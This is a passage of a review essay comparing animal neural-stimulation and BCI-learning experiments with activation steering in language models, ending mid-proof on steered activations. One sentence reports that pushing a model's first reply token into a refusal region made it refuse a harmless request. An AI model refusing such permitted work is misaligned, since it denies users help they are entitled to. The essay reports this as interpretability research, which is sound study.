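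Suppose a and b, the activities of the two pairs of imaginary neurons, vary independently and by equal amounts. After a within-manifold change that swaps the factors, only b sets the rightward velocity. Neurons 3 and 4 vary with that velocity, so the regression correctly assigns rightward errors to them. After the outside-manifold change that swaps neurons 2 and 3, natural activity makes both velocities equal to the average of a and b, so all four neurons are equally correlated with both velocities. The regression then spreads a rightward error evenly over all four neurons, and acting on it moves the cursor diagonally. The proper correction would raise only neurons 1 and 3, which now drive the cursor right. But neurons 1 and 2 always fire together, so no amount of natural activity can show that they now have different effects.

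The full networks behaved the same way. For within-manifold decoders, the estimate was almost as good after 6 trials as after 50, and retraining with it improved control. For outside-manifold decoders, both the estimate and the retraining failed. Adding noise to a correct error signal, withholding it from some units, or holding some connections fixed also hurt outside-manifold learning more than within-manifold learning. In this account, the circuit can produce the new patterns, but the learner lacks the information needed to find them.

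Gradual training should help, because each small step leaves some overlap between the activity and the new decoder. When Feulner and Clopath inserted three intermediate decoders, training worked if each step started from a network that had learned the previous decoder with a correct error signal. It failed when the network had to use its own error estimates throughout, because each step left its activity less aligned with the decoder and made the next estimate worse. But monkeys succeeded after days of coached practice, so the model is missing something that lets an animal catch up between steps.

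### Choosing new commands

According to re-aiming theory, a monkey can learn a new way to control a cursor without changing the connections in its motor cortex. The monkey already has commands for moving its arm in different directions. If the activity for a leftward reach now moves the cursor up, the monkey can use the leftward command whenever it wants the cursor to go up. It only has to learn which command to issue, because the cortex still turns each command into the same activity.

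In the theory's mathematical form, a short list of commands θ determines the activity r(θ), and the decoder D turns that activity into a cursor velocity. The animal looks for the commands that minimise

‖y* − D r(θ)‖² + cost of the input

where y* is the desired velocity. The cost term keeps the input to motor cortex within biologically plausible limits.

If only two commands can vary, the reachable activity patterns form a two-dimensional surface. The surface curves into other dimensions because neurons respond nonlinearly, but nearly all of it fits in a small flat subspace. The theory assumes that the calibration task varied the same two commands, so the intrinsic manifold estimated from that task contains almost everything the animal can reach. A within-manifold decoder still reads directions in which the reachable patterns vary a lot. An outside-manifold decoder mostly reads directions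 in which they hardly vary, so D r(θ) stays small for every θ.

In the imaginary four-neuron circuit, the two commands would set a and b, so no command could move the cursor straight to the right once neurons 2 and 3 were swapped. The animal only has to search over two numbers, whereas even this tiny circuit has 16 connections. This explains both why within-manifold learning is fast and why outside-manifold learning fails.

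The theory's proponents simulated 100 within-manifold and 100 outside-manifold decoder changes in a network of 256 neurons. With two commands, the best solutions had consistently lower errors for within-manifold decoders. With 15 to 20 commands, outside-manifold decoders worked about as well, although the network's connections had not changed. On this view, outside-manifold learning is slow because the animal has to search many more commands and learns little from the calibration task about which ones matter. But a network trained only to make reaches could not produce the required patterns even with many commands.

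The theory also predicts a bias in what monkeys can learn. Firing rates can't fall below zero, so the reachable patterns form a lopsided cone, and movement under a new decoder should be faster in the direction that the centre of the cone maps to. In 46 within-manifold sessions from three monkeys, progress towards a target declined as the target's angle from the predicted direction grew (r = −0.41, compared with −0.66 in the model). This is good evidence that the monkeys used a fixed, lopsided set of patterns, but weaker evidence for re-aiming in particular, since other ways of reusing the same patterns could produce a similar bias.

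The theory specifies which commands would work best but not how an animal finds them. It also does not easily explain the memory traces that remain in motor cortex after a monkey returns to a familiar decoder. It could explain them only if the upstream areas carried extra information, such as a signal for the current context.

### Learning through the inputs

Monkeys learned some within-manifold decoders much better than others, and alignment with the manifold cannot explain why. Gurnani, Liu and Brunton (2026), in *Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning*, looked for the reason in the way activity flows from one state to the next. Their network sets the cursor's velocity and continuously receives its position error:

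τ dx/dt = −x + W_rec r + W_in u + W_fb (p* − p)

Here x is the internal state of the units, r is their firing rates, u signals the target and when to move, and p* − p is the remaining path to the target. The constant τ sets how quickly the units respond. The cursor's position depends on all the velocities so far, so the network has to produce a suitable sequence of states, not just one correct pattern.

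After training the network on eight targets, Gurnani and colleagues froze the recurrent connections W_rec and changed the decoder. They then let only the input weights W_in and W_fb adapt over 200 trials.

| Median (5th to 95th percentile) | Within-manifold | Outside-manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Decoders tested | 170 | 135 |
| Share of missing hit rate regained | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Learning speed, from fitted curves | 24 (8–50) | 12 (6–20) |
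| Controllability, relative to an easy decoder | 0.71 (0.47–0.86) | 0.29 (0.20–0.45) |

Controllability is how easily inputs can move the network's state in a given direction. If one unit of input shifts activity by 1 along one axis but by only 0.1 along another, a decoder that reads the second axis needs ten times the input for the same cursor speed. Sequences that run against the circuit's own flow also need strong inputs, which would help explain why the monkeys could not reverse their sequences. Two decoders can therefore both lie within the manifold but require sequences of very different difficulty.

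Gurnani and colleagues tried to predict learning from a decoder's controllability and from how much the flow driven by feedback changed during retraining. Together with the average difference between the two kinds of decoder, these measures explained 52% of the variance in learning speed and 69% of the variance in improvement. Models based on geometric measures, such as the angle between old and new decoders, explained 19–26% of the variance in speed and 35–41% of the variance in improvement.

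Much of that success comes from the difference between the two kinds of decoder. Among decoders of the same kind, the dynamical measures explained 19% of the variance in speed and 30% of the variance in improvement, while the geometric measures added nothing useful. Also, one of the two dynamical measures is available only after retraining, so it partly describes the learning it is supposed to predict. The result makes dynamics a plausible source of the unexplained variation in monkeys' learning, but nobody has yet predicted a monkey's learning from its measured dynamics.

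When the team let the recurrent connections change instead of the inputs, the networks, unlike the monkeys, learned both kinds of decoder almost perfectly. The networks' activity also moved further from the original manifold. In within-manifold sessions compared at the same percentile, activity in the manifold kept 94% of its earlier share of the variance with input plasticity, 90% in monkeys, and 78% with recurrent plasticity. Input plasticity did not match the monkeys perfectly, since variance along the easy decoder's directions changed by about 40%, compared with roughly 5–20% in monkeys.

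In a final test, an additional controller network supplied the feedback through either 4 or 12 output channels. The networks learned outside-manifold decoders poorly with 4 channels, but learned both within-manifold and outside-manifold decoders well with 12, even though activity during the original task was similarly low-dimensional in both designs. Low-dimensional activity in a recording therefore isn't enough to show that a circuit will have difficulty producing patterns outside its manifold.

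### Wiring, inputs or sampled behaviour

All these accounts attribute the difficulty to a mismatch between the patterns a decoder requires and what a learner can readily adjust, but they differ on what the learner adjusts. Feulner and Clopath predict that blocking changes to connections within motor cortex would impair both within-manifold and outside-manifold learning. If monkeys instead learn by re-aiming or by adjusting inputs, within-manifold learning should largely survive. Blocking plasticity in motor cortex while leaving upstream areas intact could test these competing predictions.

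We cannot tell from existing recordings whether learning changes a circuit's inputs or its recurrent connections. The monkeys' stable repertoire seems to suggest that the inputs changed, and in Gurnani and colleagues' simulations recurrent plasticity disturbed the repertoire too much. But Feulner and Clopath's networks, which did change their recurrent connections, also learned within-manifold decoders mainly by reassociation. The teams used different learning rules, so the stable repertoire may rule out some forms of local rewiring but not all.

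The measured manifold also depends on which behaviour experimenters sample. In the re-aiming model, an unchanged circuit leaves its estimated manifold when more commands vary. Wiring still sets a limit, as the network trained only on reaches shows, but that limit may lie well beyond the patterns seen during calibration. Within a single session, the available inputs are more likely than wiring to limit learning. The models are consistent with both new connections and new inputs as explanations for learning over days.

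The reason a pattern is hard to produce affects how long it lasts when an experimenter imposes it directly. In Wärnberg and Kumar's networks, the connections rapidly cancel activity outside the manifold, so an imposed pattern should fade. If the cortex merely lacks the right input, stimulation might supply it, and the new pattern could last as long as the stimulation does.

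## What happens when neurons are stimulated directly

Direct stimulation imposes activity on a neural circuit, much as a researcher edits a language model's activations. Experimenters mostly use electrical microstimulation, which sends pulses of current through a fine electrode to excite cells and fibres near its tip, and optogenetics, which gives neurons a light-sensitive protein so that light can excite or silence them. Both usually act on a patch of tissue rather than on individually selected neurons, which limits control over the direction in which the population state moves.

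### What a failed push can show

Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, imagine a Martian who studies a clock with a tool that can move any atom. Moving atoms at random would reveal little, because a clock works through rigid parts. Moving all the atoms of one cogwheel together would show what the cogwheel drives. The atoms stand for neurons, and the rigidity that holds a cogwheel together stands for the neurons' natural correlations.

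The argument has three premises. First, a population of neurons visits only a small set of states during a task. Jazayeri and Afraz call this set the intrinsic manifold and do not assume that it is flat. Second, complex behaviour depends on the coordinated activity of many neurons. Third, stimulation rarely preserves that coordination, because a push in an arbitrary direction lies mostly outside a low-dimensional set. For a flat K-dimensional subspace of an N-dimensional space, the part of a random push that lies inside the subspace is about √(K/N) times as long as the whole push. With 1,000 neurons and a ten-dimensional subspace, that is one tenth.

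When stimulating an area doesn't change an animal's behaviour, the result is more informative if the imposed pattern was a natural one. In that case, the stimulated neurons either don't drive the behaviour or do so only together with others. If the pattern was unnatural, the area might be irrelevant, but the experimenter might also have stimulated too few neurons or missed the activity patterns that drive the behaviour. Jazayeri and Afraz therefore rank failures of unnatural stimulation among the least informative null results.

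Successful off-manifold stimulation can reveal more than successful on-manifold stimulation. If an unnatural pattern changes behaviour in a specific, predictable way, the stimulated neurons must contain something that drives the behaviour, and the correlations that the stimulation broke must be unimportant for it.

Whether a pattern counts as natural also depends on which neurons the experimenter considers. In the earlier three-neuron example, neuron 3 always matches neuron 1, and neuron 2 fires at 20 minus neuron 1's rate. Setting neurons 1 and 3 to 15 gives a natural pattern for that pair. But if neuron 2 stays at 10, the full state is (15, 10, 15), which the circuit never produces. Stimulating any subset of neurons breaks some of their correlations with the rest of the brain, so no experiment stays on the manifold in every respect.

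### Biasing a monkey's judgement of motion

In the middle temporal area (MT), a region of visual cortex, more than 90% of neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion, and neurons that prefer the same direction lie together in columns. In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome used this layout to test whether stimulating a column would change a monkey's judgement of motion. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the experiment.

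The monkey watched a patch of flickering dots. A chosen percentage of the dots moved together in one direction, while the rest reappeared at random places. The monkey then looked at one of two lights to report whether the motion was in the column's preferred direction or the opposite one, and got a drink if it was right. On a random half of the trials, the electrode delivered a 10-microampere current, pulsed 200 times a second, for as long as the dots were visible. Earlier measurements suggested that such a current directly activates neurons within about 85 micrometres of the tip, roughly the scale of a column.

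Newsome and colleagues tested 62 sites in three monkeys and found a significant effect at 30. At 29 of these, the monkey chose the column's preferred direction more often. They express the effect as the amount of visible motion that would have shifted the choices equally. In one experiment, stimulation had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction. In another, the equivalent was 20.1%.

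The bias depended closely on which neurons the current reached. The neurons' preferred direction reversed between two sites only 250 micrometres apart, and stimulating these sites biased the monkey in opposite directions. The effect also shrank or vanished when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered. A general urge to look at one of the lights would not produce this pattern.

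Jazayeri and Afraz attribute the success to the columns. Neurons in a column have similar tuning, so their natural activity varies mainly along one direction, from all quiet to all active. Suppose motion raises the rates of four such neurons by (10, 10, 10, 10), while an electrode raises them by (25, 0, 15, 0). The electrode's pattern is unnatural, but both patterns add up to 40. If the next stage uses only the sum, the difference between the patterns lies in its null space, so the electrode has the same effect as real motion.

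When neurons with different roles are intermingled, an experimenter can sometimes select them by their connections rather than their location. Jazayeri and Afraz describe a 2013 experiment by Znamenskiy and Zador in which rats discriminated between sounds. Perturbing the auditory cortex without regard to cell type made the rats less sensitive to the difference. Perturbing only the auditory cortex neurons that project to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions, instead biased the rats towards the choice predicted by those neurons' frequency tuning.

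### Recovery after silencing

While a mouse plans a movement, neurons in its premotor cortex fire differently depending on the movement. Li, Svoboda and colleagues (2016) used light to silence much of this area on one side of the brain during planning. The circuit quickly restored the activity that corresponded to the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the difference in activity between planned movements did not recover.

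Jazayeri and Afraz note that silencing both hemispheres had a stronger effect than silencing one, even after the researchers accounted for the volume of silenced tissue. The two hemispheres are tightly coupled, so the intact side can compensate for the silenced one. Jazayeri and Afraz interpret the one-sided result as an off-manifold failure, because silencing one side breaks the coordination that natural activity maintains between the hemispheres.

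But silencing both hemispheres, like silencing one, puts the cortex in a state that it doesn't visit while planning, so the manifold alone cannot explain why the circuit recovers only from one-sided silencing. Redundancy explains this more directly. The circuit can rebuild the plan in one hemisphere from the copy in the other, but no copy is left when both are silenced. Not all networks can recover like this. *The geometry of robustness in spiking neural networks* points out that most model networks lose their function quickly when part of them is damaged.

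The recovery was also selective. *Relating circuit dynamics to computation*, a summary of a talk on this line of work, reports that some dimensions of the premotor activity were remarkably robust. It uses the term "dimension-specific computation" for the idea that a small change along one dimension can affect a computation more than a large change along another.

### Large displacements with little effect on movement

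*Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation* (O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in monkeys by comparing three predictions. If motor cortex can sustain many patterns beyond those a task requires, almost any push should set off long, complex activity. If outside inputs keep cortical activity on a fixed path, the effect of every push should fade quickly. If only a few directions govern how activity unfolds, a push should have lasting effects only when part of it lies along those directions.

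The team gave excitatory neurons in two macaques a light-sensitive protein, then shone light into motor and premotor cortex for 200 milliseconds at various points before and during reaches. They recorded 205 to 246 neurons at each of four sites. The light moved the population state farther than the largest distance between any two states in ordinary reaching, but this displacement decayed rapidly once the light went off. The hand still followed its usual path. The monkeys were only slightly slower to start moving when the light hit premotor cortex at the go signal.

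A substantial part of the displacement lay inside the flat subspace of 16 to 18 dimensions that held most of the variance during reaching, so a test based on that subspace would have classed this part as natural. A standard linear model, fitted to trials without stimulation, predicted that this part would decay slowly, as ordinary activity in the subspace does, but it disappeared much faster.

Interactions between excitation and inhibition can explain this. Take one excitatory neuron with activity e and one inhibitory neuron with activity i, and suppose that both have activity 3e − 3i at the next time step. Light raises only the excitatory neuron's activity, so the state (e, i) is (1, 0). One step later, the circuit has amplified the push to (3, 3), because the excitatory neuron drives both neurons. At the following step, excitation and inhibition cancel, and the state returns to (0, 0).

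In a balanced circuit, ordinary inputs also set off this brief joint rise, so it accounts for much of the variance in a recording even though it hardly influences what the circuit does next. O'Shea and colleagues built networks of 1,500 to 2,500 excitatory and inhibitory units in which the slow activity behind reaching occupied a subspace whose dimension was only 1% of the number of units. They fitted the networks to trials without stimulation, but the networks still reproduced the large, short-lived response to light. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activity varies most, and these are not necessarily the ones that shape later activity.

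### Shifts and contractions

Electrical stimulation of two other macaques did change some of their reaches. In those sessions, the current shifted the population state and also drew the states for different reaches towards a common point. Suppose leftward and rightward reaches correspond to −1 and 1 along some direction. Shifting both by 5 gives 4 and 6, which are still 2 apart, whereas drawing them together by halving both gives −0.5 and 0.5, which are only 1 apart.

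The team measured this contraction as the variance among states with stimulation, divided by the variance without it. This ratio is 0.25 in the example and 1 for a pure shift. In primary motor cortex, sessions with stronger contraction had larger changes in hand velocity (R² = 0.632, p = 0.002). The length of the displacement did not predict the change in movement. In premotor cortex, the relationship with contraction was weaker and not significant.

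For most datasets, the network model fitted to ordinary reaches predicted how the distortion would evolve over the 200 milliseconds after stimulation. The circuit's usual dynamics therefore still applied to states far from those of ordinary reaching. The distortion lasted for hundreds of milliseconds, which counts against the idea that outside inputs return every displaced state to a fixed path.

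These data fit the idea that only a few directions matter, but the experiments did not test it by pushing activity along those directions. The electrode position and the current (20 to 160 microamperes) varied between sessions, and either could have affected both the contraction and the movement. The light and the current were also tested in different animals. O'Shea and colleagues think the purely additive effect of their light is probably a special case, since stronger light could push neurons to their maximum firing rates and also reduce the differences between reaches.

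The same area of cortex can also absorb stimulation in one task but not in another. Zheng, Wang and Cui (2025), in *Continuous sensorimotor transformation enhances robustness of neural dynamics to perturbation*, applied microstimulation to the motor cortex of monkeys that were about to reach. The stimulation delayed reaches to a stationary target but not to a moving target that the monkeys had to intercept.

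### Pushing along a line attractor

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby activity moves towards. A line attractor is a continuous line of such states. Activity that leaves the line soon returns to it, but activity on the line barely drifts along it, so its position can store a quantity for a long time.

A simple model has one coordinate, x₁, for position along the line and another, x₂, for distance from it. Each coordinate decays by a factor of e^(−t/τ) over a time t. Suppose τ is 100 seconds for x₁ and 2 seconds for x₂, and an experimenter adds 1 to each coordinate every 20 seconds. Just before the second, third and fourth pushes, x₁ would be about 0.82, 1.49 and 2.04, because pushes along the line accumulate. At the same moments, x₂ would be nearly 0, because each push away from the line decays almost completely before the next one.

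Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, found that activity in the hypothalamus of male mice changed slowly along a line, and that its position on the line tracked the intensity of aggressive behaviour. But another brain region could have been driving this activity, and only stimulating the hypothalamus directly could show whether it could sustain the activity itself.

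Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. Their microscope required each mouse's head to be fixed, which kept it from fighting, so they let it watch an aggressive mouse attack a submissive one. Many of the same neurons are active when a mouse fights and when it watches a fight. The team fitted the recordings with a model that had one slow dimension along the line and a faster one at right angles to it, and identified the neurons that contributed most to each.

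They then removed the other mice and used holographic stimulation, which shapes light to excite several chosen neurons at once. They stimulated five neurons at a time for 2 seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

| Stimulated neurons | Mice | Response to repeated pulses |
|---|---|---|
| Five that contribute most to the line | 8 | Activity built up over successive pulses and levelled off after the third |
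| Five that contribute most to the faster dimension | 7 | Activity rose during each pulse and returned to baseline |

Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither dimension did not move activity along either one. The build-up also appeared in line neurons that the light had not targeted, even after the team excluded those within 50 micrometres of a target. A slow process inside each stimulated cell cannot explain this, so connections between neurons probably help sustain the activity. The attractor was also more stable in mice whose line neurons had stronger functional connections, which fits this explanation.

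In a further test, the team moved the state along the line, then pushed it away from the line. The state returned to its new position on the line rather than to the original baseline, so the circuit had corrected the displacement away from the line but kept the displacement along it.

Vinograd and colleagues call these pushes on-manifold and off-manifold, but here "off-manifold" means away from the line, not outside natural activity. The faster dimension is active whenever a new mouse enters. The experiment therefore compares a direction in which activity naturally persists with one in which it naturally fades. It did not test a pattern that the hypothalamus never produces. Neither push visibly changed the mice's behaviour, so imposed activity can persist without visibly controlling behaviour.

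### How far crude stimulation can control behaviour

The MT experiment refutes the general claim that off-manifold interventions cannot control behaviour. The current excited neurons near the electrode indiscriminately and in step with its pulses, so it is very unlikely to have reproduced the exact pattern that moving dots evoke. It still shifted judgements in the predicted direction at 29 of the 30 sites with a significant effect.

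The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that a push works only if it has a component along a direction that later stages use and its other components do little harm. Columns make the first condition easy to meet, because raising the activity of a whole column is nearly the right push. These conditions would also explain why the size of a push predicts its effect so poorly. A 10-microampere current in MT changed decisions, while the light in motor cortex moved the population state by more than its whole normal range and left the movement intact.

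The task may also have made the MT result look cleaner than the monkeys' perception was. They could answer only by looking at one of two lights, so even a very strange sensation would have produced one of two ordinary answers. In later work from Newsome's laboratory, monkeys could report any direction of motion. Stimulated neurons and visually driven neurons with widely different preferred directions together influenced the direction they reported. The current's effect was therefore not just a product of having two options, although a report of direction still leaves out most of what an animal sees.

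Studies that collect more detailed reports do find unnatural perceptions. Electrically stimulating the primary visual cortex makes people see unfamiliar spots of light, called phosphenes. In animals, it effectively directs their gaze to the corresponding place, but it does not recreate an ordinary scene. Jazayeri and Afraz also describe an experiment that used light to stimulate single colour receptors in human eyes, on a finer scale than the eye encounters naturally. People reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before.

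*Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* (2024) describes an attempt to picture what monkeys see during stimulation. The experimenters stimulated about one cubic millimetre of inferior temporal cortex, which helps animals recognise objects, and produced images of the resulting change in perception. Most of these images looked distorted, but in one, a dog had stuck out its tongue, and in another, a monkey had turned its head and grown longer, lighter hair. An automatic scoring method classed 3 of the 20 images as natural. This evidence about naturalness comes from the images rather than a measurement of the whole population state, but it shows that untargeted stimulation can occasionally produce a coherent change.

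### Timing and prediction

Stimulation can also change only the timing of natural states. Jazayeri and Afraz propose treating time as an extra axis, with a separate manifold for each moment of a task. A push that moves activity from its third step to its tenth would then count as off-manifold, even though both states are natural. In 2008, Long and Fee cooled HVC, a brain area that controls song in birds, and the birds sang more slowly but kept the song's overall structure. Slowing a sequence of neural activity gave coherent control, whereas monkeys with a BCI could not run one backwards.

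*Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* (2026), a commentary, suggests a similar distinction between "on-dynamics" pushes, which follow the circuit's usual direction of flow, and "off-dynamics" pushes, which do not. Most artificially induced spikes would be off-dynamics, although some might happen to follow the flow. This is a proposal for new experiments and has not yet been tested.

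Testing it would require precise control of many neurons. *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex* (2025) reports that holographic stimulation of one cell in a mouse lost its effect when the light was focused 20 micrometres above or below the cell. But *Computational optimization of two-photon holographic stimulation sites in vivo* (2026) identifies accidental activation of neighbouring neurons as a critical limitation. An experimenter who targets a natural pattern may therefore produce an unnatural one.

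Simulations avoid that problem because the experimenter can push activity precisely in any direction. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* (2025) applied 100-millisecond pushes to model networks that were holding a decision in memory, and measured how often each kind of push reversed the network's choice. The pushes were along coding dimensions (those that distinguish the possible choices), along the network's other learned dimensions, or in random directions outside both. The study concludes that activity outside the coding dimensions can drive decisions because the network briefly amplifies it. An intervention that avoids the coding dimensions may therefore still change the choice.

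Those effects are hard to predict before making the push. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2026) tested networks fitted to the activity of simulated circuits with known connections. Silencing one area in a standard fitted network made every trial a success. In the original circuits, the same silencing changed the success rate by 3 percentage points in one case and should have had no effect in the other. The standard network reproduced natural activity without having learned the mechanism behind it, and this error showed only when the researchers intervened. Networks with more realistic biological constraints predicted the effects of silencing better.

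## What the animal evidence predicts for language models

The animal experiments can only predict how a language model will respond to steering if the parts of the two systems correspond. Four pairs matter most:

| Animal experiments | Language models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Firing of the recorded neurons | Residual-stream vector at one layer and token | Electrodes sample a small part of the circuit, while the vector is complete |
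| BCI decoder | Layers after the intervention | The decoder is linear and known, while the later layers are nonlinear and come from training |
| Learning over hours or days | Adaptation within a prompt, or further training | A steered model usually does neither |
| Stimulation with current or light | Steering, patching or clamping | Stimulation rarely produces an exact pattern, while an edit always does |

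Researchers have already drawn parts of this comparison. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) compares activation patching to optogenetics, because both test whether a pattern of activity causes a behaviour. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) applies neuroscientists' methods for following a population state through time to the residual stream, treating successive layers as successive moments. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares the monkeys' intrinsic manifold with the activity that language models can control.

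### Learning a pattern and having it imposed

A monkey using a BCI must produce the required pattern itself, whereas a researcher who steers a model imposes the pattern and leaves the model's weights fixed. The monkeys' trouble with outside-manifold decoders therefore doesn't imply that steering outside the natural set will fail. The stimulation experiments are more direct evidence about steering, because there too researchers imposed activity on a circuit that had no time to learn.

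The closest counterpart to BCI learning is neurofeedback, in which a person or animal sees a score computed from its own neural activity and tries to change the score. Ji-An and colleagues adapted this for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. A prompt might list 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1 depending on where the model's activations for it fell along a chosen direction. The model then had to write a new sentence that would earn a given label. It generally did better when its activations varied a lot along the direction, or when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences.

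Ji-An and colleagues consider this consistent with the finding that monkeys learn within-manifold decoders more easily. They also note that experiments in which animals and people learned to control single neurons usually last hours or days, long enough for connections to change, whereas the models had only the examples in the prompt. They suggest using drugs that block lasting changes in connections to test whether this difference matters.

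But a model that writes its own sentence can change its score by choosing suitable words, much as a monkey can re-aim by reusing a familiar command. The effect was much smaller when Ji-An and colleagues supplied the sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which also held the visible text constant, concludes that superficial mechanisms could explain earlier positive results. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) found small but significant control in three of ten models when the sentence was fixed. So the parallel with monkeys is reasonable for activity a model can reach by choosing its words, but there is little evidence for it when the words are fixed.

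### How later layers read an unnatural state

A BCI decoder applies the same rule to natural and unnatural activity. It multiplies the pulse counts by fixed weights M₂, so adding a push v to any state changes the velocity by M₂v. If f stands for the later layers of a language model, the corresponding change is

f(h + v) − f(h)

which depends on the starting state h as well as on the push.

Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs x + y − 3 when that number is positive, and 0 otherwise. In ordinary text, x and y each range from 0 to 2, but their sum never exceeds 3, so the unit always outputs 0. Adding (1, 1) to the state (0, 0) still gives an output of 0, but adding it to (1, 1) gives (2, 2), and the unit outputs 1. Grant and colleagues call such a unit a hidden pathway. Training adjusts a unit's outgoing weights only on examples that activate it, so training on ordinary text does not ensure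 that this unit will affect the output sensibly.

Very large pushes also shrink the differences between the states that different prompts produce, because most current transformers rescale the residual-stream vector to a standard size before attention or the multilayer perceptron uses it. Suppose two prompts produce the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a researcher adds (10, 10) to both. The results are (11, 10) and (10, 11). Once rescaled to length 1, they are only about 0.10 apart, compared with 1.41 before the push. The later layers then receive nearly the same input at that token for both prompts, so the model may stop performing its task.

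*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme form of this effect. Once an activation was far enough out along a straight path, a block of layers added almost the same vector to it no matter how much further it moved.

The decoder comparison has another weakness. BCI experimenters know which directions move the cursor because they chose the decoder's weights. Researchers who steer a language model usually find a direction by comparing activations. This shows that an outside observer can decode a concept from the activations, but the model's later layers may use a different direction or not use that information at all. For instance, *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how a model represents the average of a list of numbers. The straight line between the activations for two averages distinguishes them,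 but pushing the model along it gave predictions that did not match the target distribution. So when steering fails, the researcher may have chosen the wrong direction, even if the push stayed close to natural activity.

### Flat subspaces and curved sets

The monkeys' intrinsic manifold is flat by definition. In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) prefer to call such a structure a population subspace. They reserve "manifold" for the reproducible set of states that a circuit occupies, which may be curved.

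A straight push in a language model can leave a curved set, such as the loop of weekdays that Wurgaft and colleagues found, without leaving the flat subspace around it. The monkeys' difficulty with outside-manifold decoders is not evidence about this case. The reassociation result is more relevant, since the monkeys kept to their existing patterns even when the flat subspace contained others that would have worked better. But both results concern what monkeys learned to produce, not what happened when someone imposed a pattern.

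### Recurrence in cortex and in transformers

Neurons in motor cortex continually influence one another, and a neuron's activity fades unless some input sustains it. But a push to a language model's residual stream persists unless later layers cancel it.

A transformer also has a limited number of steps to make that correction, because each token's vector passes through each layer once. If every layer of a 32-layer model removed 10% of a displacement, a push after layer 20 would shrink to 28% of its original size by the end, and a push after layer 30 only to 81%. Real layers aren't so uniform. Fernando and Guitchounts found that states recovered better after displacement in the middle layers than at the start or near the end.

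A transformer can feed its final output back into its first layer only by generating a token. Attention also passes information from the altered vectors of earlier tokens to later ones. A single push can therefore have lasting effects. When Finlayson and colleagues pushed the first token of a reply into a region associated with refusal, the model refused a harmless request, and the activations of later tokens also fell in that region.

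Generated text can also hide the effect of a push. Suppose a model always picks the most likely token, and a push lowers that token's probability from 60% to 50%. The model still picks the same token, so the text doesn't show the change. A test of whether a model absorbs a push should therefore compare probabilities as well as text.

The duration of the push also matters. Steering usually adds the vector at every token, which is more like leaving the light on throughout a monkey's reach than like the 200-millisecond flashes in motor cortex. A model that recovers from a push at one token may not recover when the researcher repeats it at every token.

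### Four predictions

With these differences in mind, the animal evidence suggests four predictions about language models.

First, interventions that follow the natural set should produce graded, coherent changes in behaviour. In the mouse hypothalamus, repeated pushes along a line attractor moved activity steadily along it, although the mice's behaviour did not visibly change. In a language model, the intervention may have to follow a curve instead of a line. The prediction would fail if small steps along the curve caused sudden jumps in behaviour or incoherent answers. If straight pushes between the same endpoints worked equally well, following the curve would be unnecessary, and the shape of the natural set would matter less than the animal evidence suggests.

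Second, a model should absorb small departures from the natural set, as motor cortex did after flashes of light and premotor cortex did after silencing on one side. An unchanged output alone would not show that a language model corrects its activity, because the push might lie in a null space and pass through the remaining layers untouched. Researchers also have to check whether the displacement shrinks from layer to layer, relative to the normal distance between activations. An output that changed in proportion to the size of even the smallest pushes would count against absorption. Displacements away from the natural set that shrank no faster than equally long ones along it would count against correction in particular.

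Third, pushing activations far off the manifold should break the output. The animal evidence for this is weak, since even the very large displacements that light caused in motor cortex barely affected reaching. The main reason to expect it is that training exposes the later layers only to natural activations. Xu and colleagues assume in their model of steering that the further a push takes an activation from the manifold, the less reliably the remaining layers decode it.

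This prediction is circular if "large" means large enough to cause a breakdown, so researchers need to measure distance from the natural set independently. They also need to compare pushes of equal length. If a long push along the natural set did as much damage as an equally long push away from it, length would be the more likely cause. The prediction would also fail if models often stayed coherent far outside the set. The Golden Gate Bridge example shows that at least some extreme interventions leave the output readable.

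Fourth, being in the right region should not be enough if the sequence of states is unnatural. This prediction comes from the monkeys that could not run their neural activity backwards, although nobody imposed the reversed sequence on them. It is also less plausible for a sequence of layers than for a sequence of tokens. Within one pass through the model, the vectors of all tokens after layer 20 determine what the remaining layers compute. If those vectors fit together, how the earlier layers produced them does not affect that computation. Any mismatch with the earlier layers can affect only tokens generated later, whose attention also reads from those layers.

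Order could matter more across tokens, because a vector that is natural in one sentence may not fit among the vectors of another. A researcher could test this by inserting a natural vector at the same layer in two prompts, one where the surrounding tokens fit it and one where they don't. If the vector changed behaviour just as coherently in both prompts, that would count against the fourth prediction. Moving a vector from layer 5 to layer 25 would be a poor test, because it may not resemble anything that layer 25 normally produces, and a failure could then be a case of the third prediction.

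## Whether interventions leave the natural distribution, and when that matters

All four predictions depend on where an intervention leaves a model's activations relative to the natural set. A state passes the strictest test of naturalness only if some prompt produces exactly that state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steered activations almost never pass this test.

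### States that no prompt produces

A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space. Here the function turns a prompt into the population state at one layer and token, and the target space contains every vector the residual stream could hold. The proof compares the steered state for one prompt with the natural state for another. The squared distance between them is

g(Θ, v) = ‖r′(Θ) − (r(Θ) + v)‖²

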